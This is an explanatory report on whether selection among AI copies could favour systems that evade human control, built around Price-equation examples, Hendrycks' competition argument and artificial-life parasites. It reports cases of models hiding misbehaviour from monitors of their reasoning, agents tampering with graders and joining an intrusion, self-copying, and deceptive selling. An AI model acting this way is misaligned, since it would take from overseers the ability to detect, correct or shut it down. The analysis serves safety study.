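# Could natural selection favour AI systems that evade human control? The argument from parasites and deception, and its limits

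## The claim, and the conditions under which selection acts on software

Natural selection is the process by which a population changes because some of its members leave more descendants than others and pass on the features that helped them do so. This process doesn't depend on genes or cells, and researchers have applied the idea to computer programs since the 1960s. Some evolutionary biologists and AI researchers now fear that selection will favour AI systems that evade human control. Suppose there are many copies of AI systems, the copies differ, and some are harder for people to notice, restrict or switch off. When people try to get rid of unwanted systems, they will mostly remove the easy ones. If the remaining systems continue to be copied, the next generation will descend largely from those that were hard to remove. This can happen without anyone designing the systems to evade control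 and without the systems wanting to, much as bacteria became resistant to antibiotics.

Whether this could happen to real AI systems depends on conditions that biologists have stated quite exactly.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual statement of the conditions for natural selection comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who in 1970 named three things a population needs before selection can act on it. Its members must differ (variation), the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that cause those different rates (heredity). The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin reworded the conditions in 1985 so that they no longer referred to bodies or behaviour, which makes them easy to apply to software.

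Selection cannot act on a program that copies itself to spare machines on a network if all the copies are identical, however fast it spreads. According to Boudry and Friederich, this is true of most computer viruses, which multiply but have no source of new variants. AI systems vary more easily because users train a published model a little further for their own purposes, rewrite its instructions or connect it to different tools. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects AI agents (systems that take actions over many steps) to differ in their goals, planning ability and picture of the world.

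Heredity seems the easiest condition to meet, since computers copy files almost perfectly. Hendrycks calls it retention and also counts cases where a developer trains a new model from scratch on an old model's data, or where one agent imitates another. But the feature that helped the original must also appear in the copy and help it. If a system escapes notice only because it sits on a neglected server, its copies elsewhere don't inherit that advantage.

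Differential reproduction requires that some variants leave more copies than others because of how they differ. A variant's fitness is the number of copies it is expected to leave per round. In an invented example that combines all three conditions, ten of 1,000 running copies of a program carry a change that makes them harder to detect. In each round every copy makes one more, and then the operators sweep their machines, deleting 60 per cent of the ordinary copies and 40 per cent of the altered ones. An ordinary copy therefore leaves 0.8 copies per round on average, and an altered one 1.2. After fifteen rounds about 35 ordinary copies and 154 altered ones remain, so the altered share of the population has risen from 1 per cent to 82 per cent.

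Hendrycks rests the conditions on the Price equation, an accounting identity that holds for any population, living or not. Write w for the number of copies an individual leaves, W for the average of w, z for the trait (here 1 for altered copies and 0 for ordinary ones), and d for the average difference in z between an individual's copies and the individual itself. Then:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × d)/W

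The first term measures selection and is zero if all individuals have the same z or leave the same number of copies. The second term measures how far copies differ from their originals and is zero when copying is exact. In the first round of the example, the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.4, or 0.00396, and W is 0.804, so the share of altered copies rises from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. If copies did not inherit the change, the second term would cancel this gain.

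Before counting copies, one has to decide what is being copied. Candidates include a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), an agent's program, a prompt and a stored memory, and the result can depend on which is counted. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) count instances, each a fixed amount of computing power that is enough to run one copy of a reference model. Instances that share an inherited policy form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they put at three months to a year, so one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

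All this sets a low bar. Plenty of processes that nobody would call wild evolution clear it, dog breeding among them.

### Evasion, and three ways to arrive at it

*Evasion* here means any heritable trait that makes people less likely to find, limit, alter or stop a system, whether or not the system intends it. A program has this trait if it uses so little processor time that no one investigates it. A model that behaves well in tests but not elsewhere also has it, provided its copies do the same. Hendrycks similarly uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that helps a system propagate at the expense of others, without making any claim about motives.

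An AI system might come to evade control through selection over many copies, through training that rewards evasion, or by reasoning from a goal. This report is about selection, which needs to be distinguished from the other two because most of the striking evidence is for them.

In training, developers adjust a model towards whatever scores well, and concealment may score well. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and continued it. A penalty on what the developers could see was enough to produce this result, without a population of rival copies.

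Reasoning from a goal requires even less, since a system with no ancestors could infer that it must stay switched on to achieve its goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The broader view, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, is that staying switched on and gathering resources are useful for almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable system will pursue them whatever its purpose.

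The difference matters for interpreting reports of AI systems misbehaving. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face. This was evasion by any ordinary standard, but nothing in the account suggests that the agents that fooled the grader left more copies than the others. It is therefore evidence about training or goal-directed reasoning, and hardly any about selection.

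Boudry and Friederich also argue that a system that sees through its selectors and hides its selfish aims must already have those aims, so its deception cannot explain where they came from. To count as Darwinian, they argue, the trait would have to build up over many generations while developers failed at every stage to select against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that deception gives a system leverage over people wherever the deception came from, and that a system could use this leverage to gain the ability to copy itself with heritable variation. Training might then produce deceptive systems on which natural selection later acts.

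### Breeders and ecosystems

Lewontin's conditions leave open who or what does the selecting. *Evolvable AI*, a Perspective by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in PNAS on 20 April 2026, divides its subject mainly by this question. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels is an AI researcher. They use *evolvable AI* to mean AI systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a *breeder scenario*, people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In an *ecosystem scenario*, systems multiply in an open environment without human permission, and success means only persisting and spreading.

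The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system from 2025, illustrates breeding. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, and has a language model write a modified version. It then tests that version on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a suite of programming exercises. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the scores largely determine which agents become parents of further versions.

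Müller and colleagues see this system as moving gradually towards an ecosystem, because its agents get better at coding, which the system uses to make new agents. Boudry objects that people chose both tests and that none of the agents reproduces in the wild. On the definitions just given, Boudry is right about the present system, since people still control both the selection criterion and the copying. It remains an open question whether they would keep that control as the agents improved.

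The standard example of an ecosystem of programs is Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time over many generations, without anyone scoring them. Parasitic programs appeared, though nobody had planned them. None of the programs could leave the simulation.

Boudry and Friederich had already drawn much the same distinction, using the words *domesticated* and *feral*. Animals are domesticated if people control their reproduction, and feral if they have escaped that control. Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over which ones it copied.

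### From Butler to the PNAS exchange

The idea is nearly as old as the theory of evolution. Samuel Butler, an English novelist, predicted in 1863 that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world", and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us. In 1991 Farmer and Belin argued in an essay on artificial life that self-reproducing programs could evolve beyond human control, and that people should therefore act early to shape them.

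The current debate began in 2023, when Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, based the argument on Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. He argued that competition between companies and between states would let natural selection shape AI, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He acknowledged that unprecedented coordination could prevent this competition and therefore the selection. Boudry and Friederich replied in *Philosophical Studies* that developers are breeding AI systems, largely for docility, and that Hendrycks had moved from a minimal definition of selection to a much stronger one. They agreed with him that AI systems could be a grave danger if they went feral and reproduced without supervision.

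Müller and colleagues then accepted parts of both sides' arguments. They kept the distinction between breeding and blind evolution and did not say that AI already evolves freely, but they thought the field was moving that way. Boudry answered within a month in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and in a letter to PNAS. By 2 July, when Müller and colleagues replied, the dispute had narrowed to how near the danger is. They pointed to experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting, which they granted was "not yet a consequence of evolution" but said opens the way to evolution. A week later, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) called Müller and colleagues' distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but objected that regulators could hardly apply it without measurable thresholds for when a deployed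 system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

### The argument in steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. AI systems will exist in many copies that differ in heritable ways.
2. The resources they run on, chiefly processor time and memory (*compute*), are limited.
3. Evasion raises the number of copies a system leaves.
4. People cannot find and remove every evader.
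5. Therefore evaders will spread.

Boudry and Friederich accept the first premise only in a weak form. Engineers make large, planned changes and borrow freely from one another's systems, so lines of descent mix and selection has a weaker effect.

Nobody in the exchange denies that compute is limited. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institute where Szathmáry works, goes further and warns that an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert resources that humans need to survive. The argument does not strictly require limited compute, since the altered copies in the invented example above took over even though machines never ran short. But when compute is scarce, one system's gain becomes a loss for other systems, and perhaps for people.

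The third premise is the most contested. Boudry and Friederich argue that it is false as long as people decide what to copy, because people retrain or drop systems they catch misbehaving. Müller and colleagues reply that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Lo and Zhao treat the premise as a matter of degree. In their model, an AI instance either uses all its resources to replicate itself or gives up a fraction c of them to help people. In each generation, a failure strikes a whole lineage at once with probability p, and people may then restore some of its instances. If people restore only the instances that helped and offer no other reward, and if no lineage can restore itself, selection favours a lineage in which a share p/c of the instances help, or all of them once p reaches c. If failures occur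 in 2 per cent of generations and helping takes 10 per cent of an instance's resources, that share is one fifth. It is zero if people cannot tell which instances helped. Weak penalties leave selfish replication advantageous, while very strong ones can make feigning compliance or evading control more advantageous than complying. Evasion therefore raises the number of copies under some regimes of human control but not others, and the model shows only the direction of each condition's effect.

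Boudry more or less grants the fourth premise for feral systems, which he thinks would be very hard to eradicate. He expects a continuing arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome.

The conclusion follows if "spread" means that evaders make up a growing share of the population, but their numbers need not grow. If the operators in the example had deleted 51 per cent of the altered copies in each sweep instead of 40, each altered copy would have left 0.98 copies per round on average. After thirty rounds, the population would have fallen from 1,000 copies to about five altered copies and one ordinary one, so evaders would be the majority of a population that was dying out.

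## How competition for computing power could reward systems that ignore constraints

In the example above, the altered copies spread because the operators deleted fewer of them. A variant can also spread by getting more compute than its rivals, since every copy needs processor time and memory to run. If following a rule reduces a system's compute, or loses it work that brings compute in, selection will favour variants that ignore the rule unless something makes up for the loss. The size of the disadvantage depends on how compute turns into copies.

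### Two routes from compute to copies

Usually people allocate the compute. A company might run several versions of a customer-service agent, find that one resolves more requests per dollar, and move its budget to that version. This can happen even if the agent has no drive to multiply and no access to a server. Lo and Zhao base their model largely on this route, in which AI instances bring in revenue and attention that lead to more instances in the next cycle of training and deployment. They measure population in compute, so a version that gets twice the compute has doubled its population, even if it still runs as one large model.

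In principle, a system could also acquire compute by itself. It might sell code and use the money to rent servers, or use stolen passwords to run on other people's machines. People have some control over the first method, because customers have to pay and a cloud company has to accept the order, but they can't stop the theft until they notice it.

A rule that barely hinders an AI system when it is allocated computing power can severely hinder it when it has to acquire its own. For example, an agent might have to ask permission before spending money. If it waits an hour for an answer, it finishes fewer tasks that day, but it loses little output per unit of compute if other work can use its processors in the meantime. If it asks to rent a server for another copy of itself, however, it will probably be refused, and the copy won't be made.

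Spending limits lower an agent's total output, but its output per dollar may rise if it spends on the most useful things first. Where managers allocate computing power, the effect of a limit on an agent's share therefore depends on whether they reward total output or output per dollar. For a system that rents its own servers, a spending limit restricts how many copies of itself it can run. An agent that relies on managers for computing power and refuses one request in fifty loses at most about 2 per cent of its output if requests are of similar size. A self-supporting system that refuses to steal can spend only what it earns.

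The two routes differ most in how shutdown affects a lineage. A company that stops an agent can restart it later from the same files, so accepting shutdown does the lineage almost no harm. Nobody restarts a copy that was running without permission, so if such copies stop when told to, their lineage loses every one that people find.

### What the Price equation measures

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates the effect of compute moving between systems from the effect of the systems themselves changing. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it from a few definitions. Sort the population into types, and for each type write:

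- q for its share of all compute in this round;
- w for its fitness, here the units of compute it holds next round for each unit it holds now;
- z for the trait of interest, here 1 if the type skips a required check and 0 if it runs the check;
- q′ for the share of next round's compute that descends from it, which equals q × w/W, where W is the average of w over the whole population;
- d for the average value of z among its descendants, minus its own z.

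The average of z in the next round is the sum of q′ × (z + d) over all types. Subtracting the present average, the sum of q × z, leaves:

change in the average of z = sum of (q′ − q) × z + sum of q′ × d

Replacing q′ with q × w/W turns the first sum into Cov(w, z)/W and the second into E(w × d)/W, as in the earlier form of the equation. E is the population average weighted by q. Cov is the covariance, the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive if types that skip the check tend to gain compute.

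The covariance term is the selection term, and it reflects only compute that moves from one type to another. The transmission term covers everything that changes a system between one round and the next. Putting the check back into some copies makes this term negative. If engineers instead remove the check from every new version because users find it annoying, the average of z rises even though no variant has outcompeted another. A decline in safety across a whole industry is therefore not by itself evidence of selection.

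Critics such as Nowak and Highfield call the equation a tautology. Frank, who had called it that himself, replies that it restates total change exactly and is useful in the way other mathematical identities are. Either way, it can't show whether skipping a check brings a system more compute, which someone has to measure. It also can't predict many rounds ahead without further assumptions about how w and d will behave.

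### A variant with a 5 per cent advantage

Suppose agents must check that they are allowed to use a file before they open it. One variant skips this check, which lets it do 5 per cent more work per unit of compute. It starts with 1 per cent of the compute, and each round a manager reallocates all compute in proportion to the work done.

The variant's odds are its compute divided by everyone else's. They start at 1/99 and grow by a factor of 1.05 each round, so after n rounds they are 1.05ⁿ/99. The variant has half the compute when the odds reach 1, which happens at n = ln 99/ln 1.05 ≈ 94.2, so it passes half in round 95.

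The variant spreads slowly at first. In the first round the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.05, or 0.000495, and W is 1.0005, so the variant's share rises from 1 per cent to 1.05 per cent. After 47 rounds it is 9 per cent. The share grows by 1.2 percentage points a round as it nears 50 per cent. The time this takes depends on the length of a round. If a scheduling program reallocates processors every hour, 95 rounds take four days. If a round is one of Lo and Zhao's generations of three months to a year, they take between 24 and 95 years, and nobody would expect conditions to stay the same for that long.

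The transmission term can limit the variant's spread. If engineers restore the check in 2 per cent of the variant's copies each round, its share levels off at 58 per cent.

The people who allocate compute can also reverse the result. If they withdraw a fraction x of the variant's compute for the violation, its odds are multiplied by 1.05 × (1 − x) each round, so they fall once x exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. They could reach this level by catching one violator in twenty each round and stopping it altogether. Light enforcement can therefore offset a small advantage, provided that they can tell which systems broke the rule.

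Lo and Zhao work out what happens when evaluators can't always tell whether a system is complying. Let c be the share of its resources that a system gives up by complying (here 1/21), and let ε be the chance that an evaluator mistakes a violator for a complier or the reverse. Complying then leaves a system better off only if the penalty exceeds c/(1 − 2ε + cε). With no errors, this threshold is the same 4.8 per cent. It rises to 5.9 per cent if evaluators get one case in ten wrong, and to 22 per cent if they get four in ten wrong. If they do no better than chance, even taking away all of a supposed violator's compute isn't enough.

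These thresholds assume that copies are penalised separately. A provider might instead ban every copy of a variant at once. If there is a 1 per cent chance of this each round, the variant has only a 38 per cent chance of lasting 95 rounds, even though its average growth factor relative to the others is still above 1 (1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04).

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study an extreme case of such shared risk in *Alignment by Socialization*. The environment rewards completing the task in 80 per cent of generations and proper conduct in the other 20 per cent, and only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. A lineage whose copies always pursue the task dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80 per cent of its copies pursue the task and 20 per cent behave properly, although its copies are then rewarded only 68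 per cent of the time on average, instead of 80. Whether ignoring a constraint helps a lineage grow can therefore depend on whether the penalty hits one copy or all of them, as well as on its average size.

### A market that selected for wrong answers

The 5 per cent is an invented number, but an experiment has shown this kind of selection acting on language models. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran markets of twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each task). In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a program replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten copy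 of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer. Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other market, agents lost nothing for mistakes but paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Average use fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. An agent using 309 tokens a round would go bankrupt in its fifth round, and one using 160 in its seventeenth, so prompts that made the model write less had far longer to be copied. The surviving prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator".

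The agents didn't know the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory between rounds, so they could not have been scheming. Accuracy collapsed because the model needs to write out its working to get such sums right, and writing it out cost money. Biologists call characteristics linked in this way correlated traits, meaning that selection on one also changes the other. A safety check that uses compute could disappear in the same way, without anyone deciding to remove it.

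Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which the program removed two agents at random each round, leaving only the transmission term and chance. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting alone tended to make prompts more careful. In the market that charged for tokens, selection pushed accuracy down despite this tendency.

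The experimenters set the rules and copied the agents themselves, so this was careless breeding rather than natural selection. The agents also had nobody to evade. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a payment rule can breed out a trait its designers value but forgot to reward. The market with fines is evidence that including that trait in the rule can prevent this.

### Hendrycks's argument from competition

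In a set of lecture slides, Hendrycks argues that evolution by natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour, that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies. Boudry, a critic of this argument, broadly accepts the first premise. In his Quillette essay, he calls Darwinian selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it works in software as well as in living things.

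Hendrycks illustrates the mechanism with a story in the longer paper. Companies give their agents goals along with side-constraints, such as not lying or not breaking the law. A less responsible company tells its agent only not to get caught. That agent has a few more options than its law-abiding rivals, so it performs better, and competitors either copy it or lose business. Managers check their agents less and less, because checking is slow and months go by without an error. They give the agents control of bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Agents that deceive their overseers, or make themselves hard to remove, stay in use. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, and people lose their influence over what happens next.

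A looser constraint gives an agent extra options, which help if it chooses well among them and nobody responds to its having them. In practice courts and customers do respond, so the net benefit depends on whether the gain exceeds the expected penalty, as in the 5 per cent example. There is evidence that the gain can be real. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The models changed through training, not because some were copied more than others. Success and deception did rise together, as the covariance term would require, but the simulated audiences didn't punish the deception.

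Greater autonomy is the most plausible part of this scenario, because supervision costs money every day and serious failures are rare. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a thousand agents each had a 1 per cent chance of serious failure on every task, about fifty would complete 300 tasks without one, and managers would trust those fifty with more autonomy.

Hendrycks imagines military leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, and a 100 per cent chance of losing the war if they hold back while the enemy does not. If they consider defeat as bad as losing control, they will accept the 10 per cent risk. If both sides reason this way, the advantage may cancel out while the risks remain, and if these risks are independent, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one side loses control. This is a sound account of an arms race,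 but it relies on the choices of two rivals rather than on selection among varying copies. Selection through war would require many contests, with the winners' systems copied afterwards, and major wars are too rare for that. However, armed forces also copy one another in peacetime, so selection could still act, though more slowly.

If the people who allocate compute can see only whether work looks good, selection fairly directly favours deception. Hendrycks lists both being useful and merely appearing useful among the traits likely to spread. A system can most easily appear useful without being so when nobody can check the result, for instance when it knows more than the person judging it. This is harder in work such as programming, where tests catch many errors. An army wants weapons that deceive the enemy but not its own commanders. Nobody has shown whether selecting for the first kind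 of deception would also produce the second, as selecting for short answers produced wrong ones.

Power-seeking is the step in the argument that depends most on how systems get copied. If a system supports itself, gathering servers gives it room for more copies. If people allocate the computing power, an agent that hoards servers it doesn't need looks expensive. Hendrycks grants in an appendix that amassing power and self-preservation can each lower fitness, so his argument doesn't establish in advance that selection will favour either. His example of two systems is stronger. One is easy to switch off, and the other is so bound up with daily operations that switching it off would cause trouble. The second will last longer, but an old payroll program can last for the same reason without seeking anything.

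Hendrycks doubts that the reasons natural selection sometimes favours cooperation would lead AI systems to cooperate with people. Animals return favours, but he thinks AI systems far more capable than people would gain little from trading with them. Animals also help relatives and members of their group, but the same tendency would lead AI systems to favour one another. Lo and Zhao's model supports part of this, since benefits that people pass on to all AI systems alike give no advantage to the ones that help. But in the model, returning favours requires only that people control something the systems need, not that they be as capable as the systems.

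In normal times, without shared failures, a system that helps people does at least as well as one that doesn't if r × B is at least c. Here c is again what a system gives up by helping, and B is the reward people give, both as shares of a system's normal yield. The value of r runs from 0, when people reward at random, to 1, when they always identify the helpers. If people judge correctly 80 per cent of the time, r is 0.6, and a system that gives up 10 per cent of its yield to help needs a reward of about 17 per cent. People who allocate compute can give that much. Hendrycks's pessimism is much better supported once systems can get compute for themselves.

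Hendrycks applies the word "selfish" widely to behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others. On his account, a system that automates a task and leaves people without jobs has behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of humans. This usage would also cover pocket calculators that displaced clerks, and any product that sells well and drives out a rival, even though its buyers may be better off.

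*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues instead that people select AI for satisfying its users, which makes it submissive or sycophantic, the opposite of selfish. Hendrycks also expects sycophancy and warns of systems that tell users what they want to hear, so the disagreement is about whether to call this behaviour selfish. The important difference is whether the buyer ends up worse off, which high sales can't show because flattering and accurate chatbots may both sell well. It's therefore better to reserve "selfish" for systems that spread while leaving those who copy or host them worse off.

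Hendrycks sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection, because people under competitive pressure choose what keeps them competitive. Competition does narrow their choices. But unlike a drought or a predator, a manager who finds that the payment rule is selecting against safety checks can change the rule in the next round.

Hendrycks says that his argument, unlike others about AI risk, leaves only a question of degree, because the conditions for natural selection will be met. Meeting them guarantees that some traits will spread, but not that those traits will be harmful, because the covariance between ignoring constraints and gaining compute can be positive or negative. In the 5 per cent example, its sign depended on whether the allocators withdrew more or less than 4.8 per cent.

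### When compute is growing

In the example so far, total compute has been fixed, so the variant that skipped the check could grow only as the others shrank. In practice, companies keep adding machines, so suppose the total grows fivefold a year, a rate chosen only for illustration.

Growth in total compute does not change the odds in the example, which still rise by a factor of 1.05 a round, and the variant still passes half in round 95. But the systems that run the check now gain compute even as their share falls. If a round lasts a week, there is about 19 times as much compute after 95 rounds. The rule-following systems then hold 49 per cent of it instead of 99, but this is about nine times as much compute as they had at the start, so a company that ran them would see its business grow.

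The rule-followers eventually shrink only if the variant's advantage per round is larger than the growth of total compute per round. If compute grows fivefold a year and rounds are monthly, it grows about 14 per cent a round. This is more than the variant's 5 per cent advantage, so the rule-followers keep growing for as long as the boom lasts. If rounds are weekly, compute grows only about 3 per cent a round, and the rule-followers begin to shrink once the variant holds about 63 per cent of all compute. Variants can also grow independently, each out of its own revenue. Lo and Zhao consider this case, in which the ratio between two lineages depends on the difference in their growth rates. The ratio of the faster lineage to the slower grows without limit, though the slower one may never lose any processors.

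A boom therefore removes some of the reason for conflict, since a system can gain without taking anything from other systems or people. It also makes speed more valuable, because when new machines come online every week, a variant that waits for approval before using them falls behind one that doesn't.

Growth in the number of agents can also weaken enforcement. Suppose a team of auditors catches and stops 10 per cent of violators each round, above the 4.8 per cent threshold. If the number of agents grows fivefold in a year and the team can still examine only as many as before, it will catch about 2 per cent, and agents that skip the check will again have an advantage. Lo and Zhao find a similar dilution in their model, where people have a fixed capacity to restore systems after failures. As AI instances multiply, each receives less of that help on average, and if the instances can keep growing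 without it, selection eventually stops favouring those that benefit people.

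## Parasites in biology and in populations of computer programs

An agent that skips a check saves 5 per cent of its effort but still does the rest of the work that gets it copied. Some replicators save far more by leaving the copying to others. A replicator is a parasite if it uses another replicator's resources or copying machinery and lowers the other's fitness. Parasites have appeared unplanned in populations of simple programs, which suggests that exploitation can arise without a designer. Most parasites don't wipe out their hosts, which is one of the main arguments against alarm.

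### Why copying invites parasites

The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues Mills and Peterson showed in 1967 how fast a replicator can shed whatever doesn't help it multiply. They put RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, into a test tube with the virus's copying enzyme and a supply of nucleotides, the units that make up RNA. Inside a bacterium, this RNA has to carry instructions for an essential part of the enzyme and for the virus's coat, but in the tube it needed neither, because the experimenters supplied the enzyme and copying didn't require a coat. They moved a small sample to a fresh tube 74 times, cutting the wait between transfers from 20 minutes to 5. Molecules that multiplied faster made up more of each sample.

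By the end, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length and was down to about 550 nucleotides. It multiplied much faster than its ancestor and could no longer infect a bacterium. The virus's full RNA is now measured at about 4,200 nucleotides, somewhat more than Spiegelman's group assumed.

The experimenters supplied this RNA's copying machinery, so it wasn't a parasite in the strict sense. Suppose instead that the replicators carry their own. Each has a site where a neighbour can attach and a longer stretch that lets it copy any neighbour it attaches to. A copying error then deletes the longer stretch from one of them. The mutant can't copy anything, but its neighbours still copy it, and they finish sooner because they work piece by piece and it has fewer pieces.

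A parasite can have much less code to copy than its host. In Tierra, the simulation from the early 1990s mentioned above, the original program had 80 instructions and an early parasite had 45. If copying takes one step per instruction and a host is always available, then in 720 steps the full-length program can double nine times and the parasite sixteen times. One full-length program would become 512, and one parasite would become 65,536.

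In practice a host isn't always free. Parasites fill the available space and occupy replicators that could have been copying one another. As replicators become rare, copying slows for both them and the parasites, and the whole population may die out.

### Parasites in evolving programs

*Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes Steen Rasmussen's Coreworld as the first system to let self-copying programs mutate. Rasmussen took Core War, a game in which programs fight over a simulated computer's memory, and added random errors. Some interesting evolution followed, but so many of the mutants were unstable that nobody could run proper experiments.

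Thomas Ray, an ecologist, wrote Tierra's instruction set and its 80-instruction ancestor, which only copied itself. He also wrote a scheduler to share out processor time and, as *The Artificial Life Lesson* describes, a "reaper" that killed programs when memory filled up. To make Tierra more stable, he let each program write only to its own block of memory. Programs could still read and run code in their neighbours' blocks, which made parasites possible.

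A Tierra program finds the next piece of code it needs by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern. The 45-instruction parasites had lost the loop that does the copying, so their search led them to a neighbour's loop, which they ran instead. Then 79-instruction hosts evolved that resisted these parasites, followed by 51-instruction parasites that could use the new hosts. The hyper-parasites that evolved next had a working loop of their own, and when a parasite ran it, the parasite's processor time went into copying the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites out. Some descendants of the hyper-parasites came to depend on one another for part of the copying, and 27-instruction cheaters then exploited them.

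The first parasites did their hosts less harm than the word suggests. Every program had its own slice of processor time, so a parasite could run its host's code without using the host's time. The harm came from the parasite's offspring, which filled memory and caused the reaper to delete the host sooner. Fortuna and colleagues prefer to call such programs cheaters.

Experimenters built parasitism into Avida, a research platform that Adami, Ofria and Brown began in 1993. Avida's programs get extra processor time for performing small logical tasks. A parasite runs inside a host and uses the host's processor time, but it can infect only hosts that perform at least one of the same tasks. A host can therefore become resistant by changing its tasks, though it may lose the processor time they brought, and parasites that pick up the new tasks can infect it again. Zaman and colleagues reported in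 2014 that hosts evolved to perform more complex tasks with parasites than without them. This shows that parasites can push their hosts to become more capable, but not that parasites arise by themselves.

Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, used an automata chemistry called Stringmol, a simulation whose "molecules" are short programs that react by running on one another. In Stringmol, a program copies its partner instead of itself, as RNA molecules may have done before there were cells. The experimenters wrote the instruction set and a first replicator of 65 instructions, set small chances of copying errors and of decay, and placed the programs on a grid where each could react only with its neighbours. They did not design the parasites, which appeared almost at once, and 12 of the 20 runs ended in extinction.

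In the runs that survived, the replicators at first tended to become shorter, as one would expect. But they also evolved ways of copying more slowly. Before copying its partner, a replicator would overwrite itself with its own code, which took time but changed nothing. This helped because it delayed parasites too, reducing their relative speed advantage. As a hypothetical example, if a replicator takes 60 steps to copy and a parasite takes 20, the parasite copies three times as fast. If both need 60 extra steps, the times become 120 and 80, and the parasite copies only 1.5 times as fast.

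Later replicators ran part of the copying routine on the partner, so copying went ahead only if the partner carried the right code. Parasites that carried it were hardly shorter than the replicators. In the run that Hickinbotham and colleagues examined most closely, only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic when parasitism was at its lowest. Once parasites were rare, the replicators lost their burdensome defences and parasites returned.

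Most of the new parasites were broken replicators rather than descendants of older parasites, so they already carried much of the code that the defences checked for. Transmissible cancers are a rough counterpart in animals. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) explains that certain tumours of dogs and Tasmanian devils began in the animals' own cells and became lineages that pass from one animal to another. If AI agents came to check one another's credentials, a damaged copy of a trusted agent might likewise be more dangerous than an outsider.

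People wrote the first replicators in Tierra, Avida and Stringmol. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, contrasts these systems with Nanopond, in which self-copying programs emerge from scratch. Tierra and Stringmol are good evidence that parasites emerge once programs copy one another imperfectly and can access one another's copying code. They are much weaker evidence of how likely ordinary software is to meet those conditions, because their designers set them up to meet them.

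### What keeps parasites in check

Parasites evolve to be milder only if harsher strains leave fewer copies than milder ones in the short term. The eventual loss of hosts isn't enough by itself, because a strain that spreads faster today displaces a milder one even if both run out of hosts next year.

Separation in space can protect replicators from parasites. In Stringmol, replicators spread into empty parts of the grid while parasites multiplied behind them and destroyed those at the rear. The front kept moving, so some replicators always stayed ahead. In runs without a grid, where any program could meet any other, parasites could drive the population to extinction at any time.

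Compartments work in a similar way. Suppose one molecule in five is a parasite, and each droplet starts with three molecules picked at random. About half the droplets (0.8³) will contain no parasites and can fill up with replicators. If each droplet starts with thirty molecules, only about one in 800 will contain no parasites. AI agents that all share one platform are more like the undivided mixture than the droplets.

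Harm can also cost a parasite directly, by shortening the time it has to spread. Epidemiologists measure a parasite's success by R₀, the number of new hosts that one infected host infects when no others have the disease yet:

R₀ = β/(μ + α + γ)

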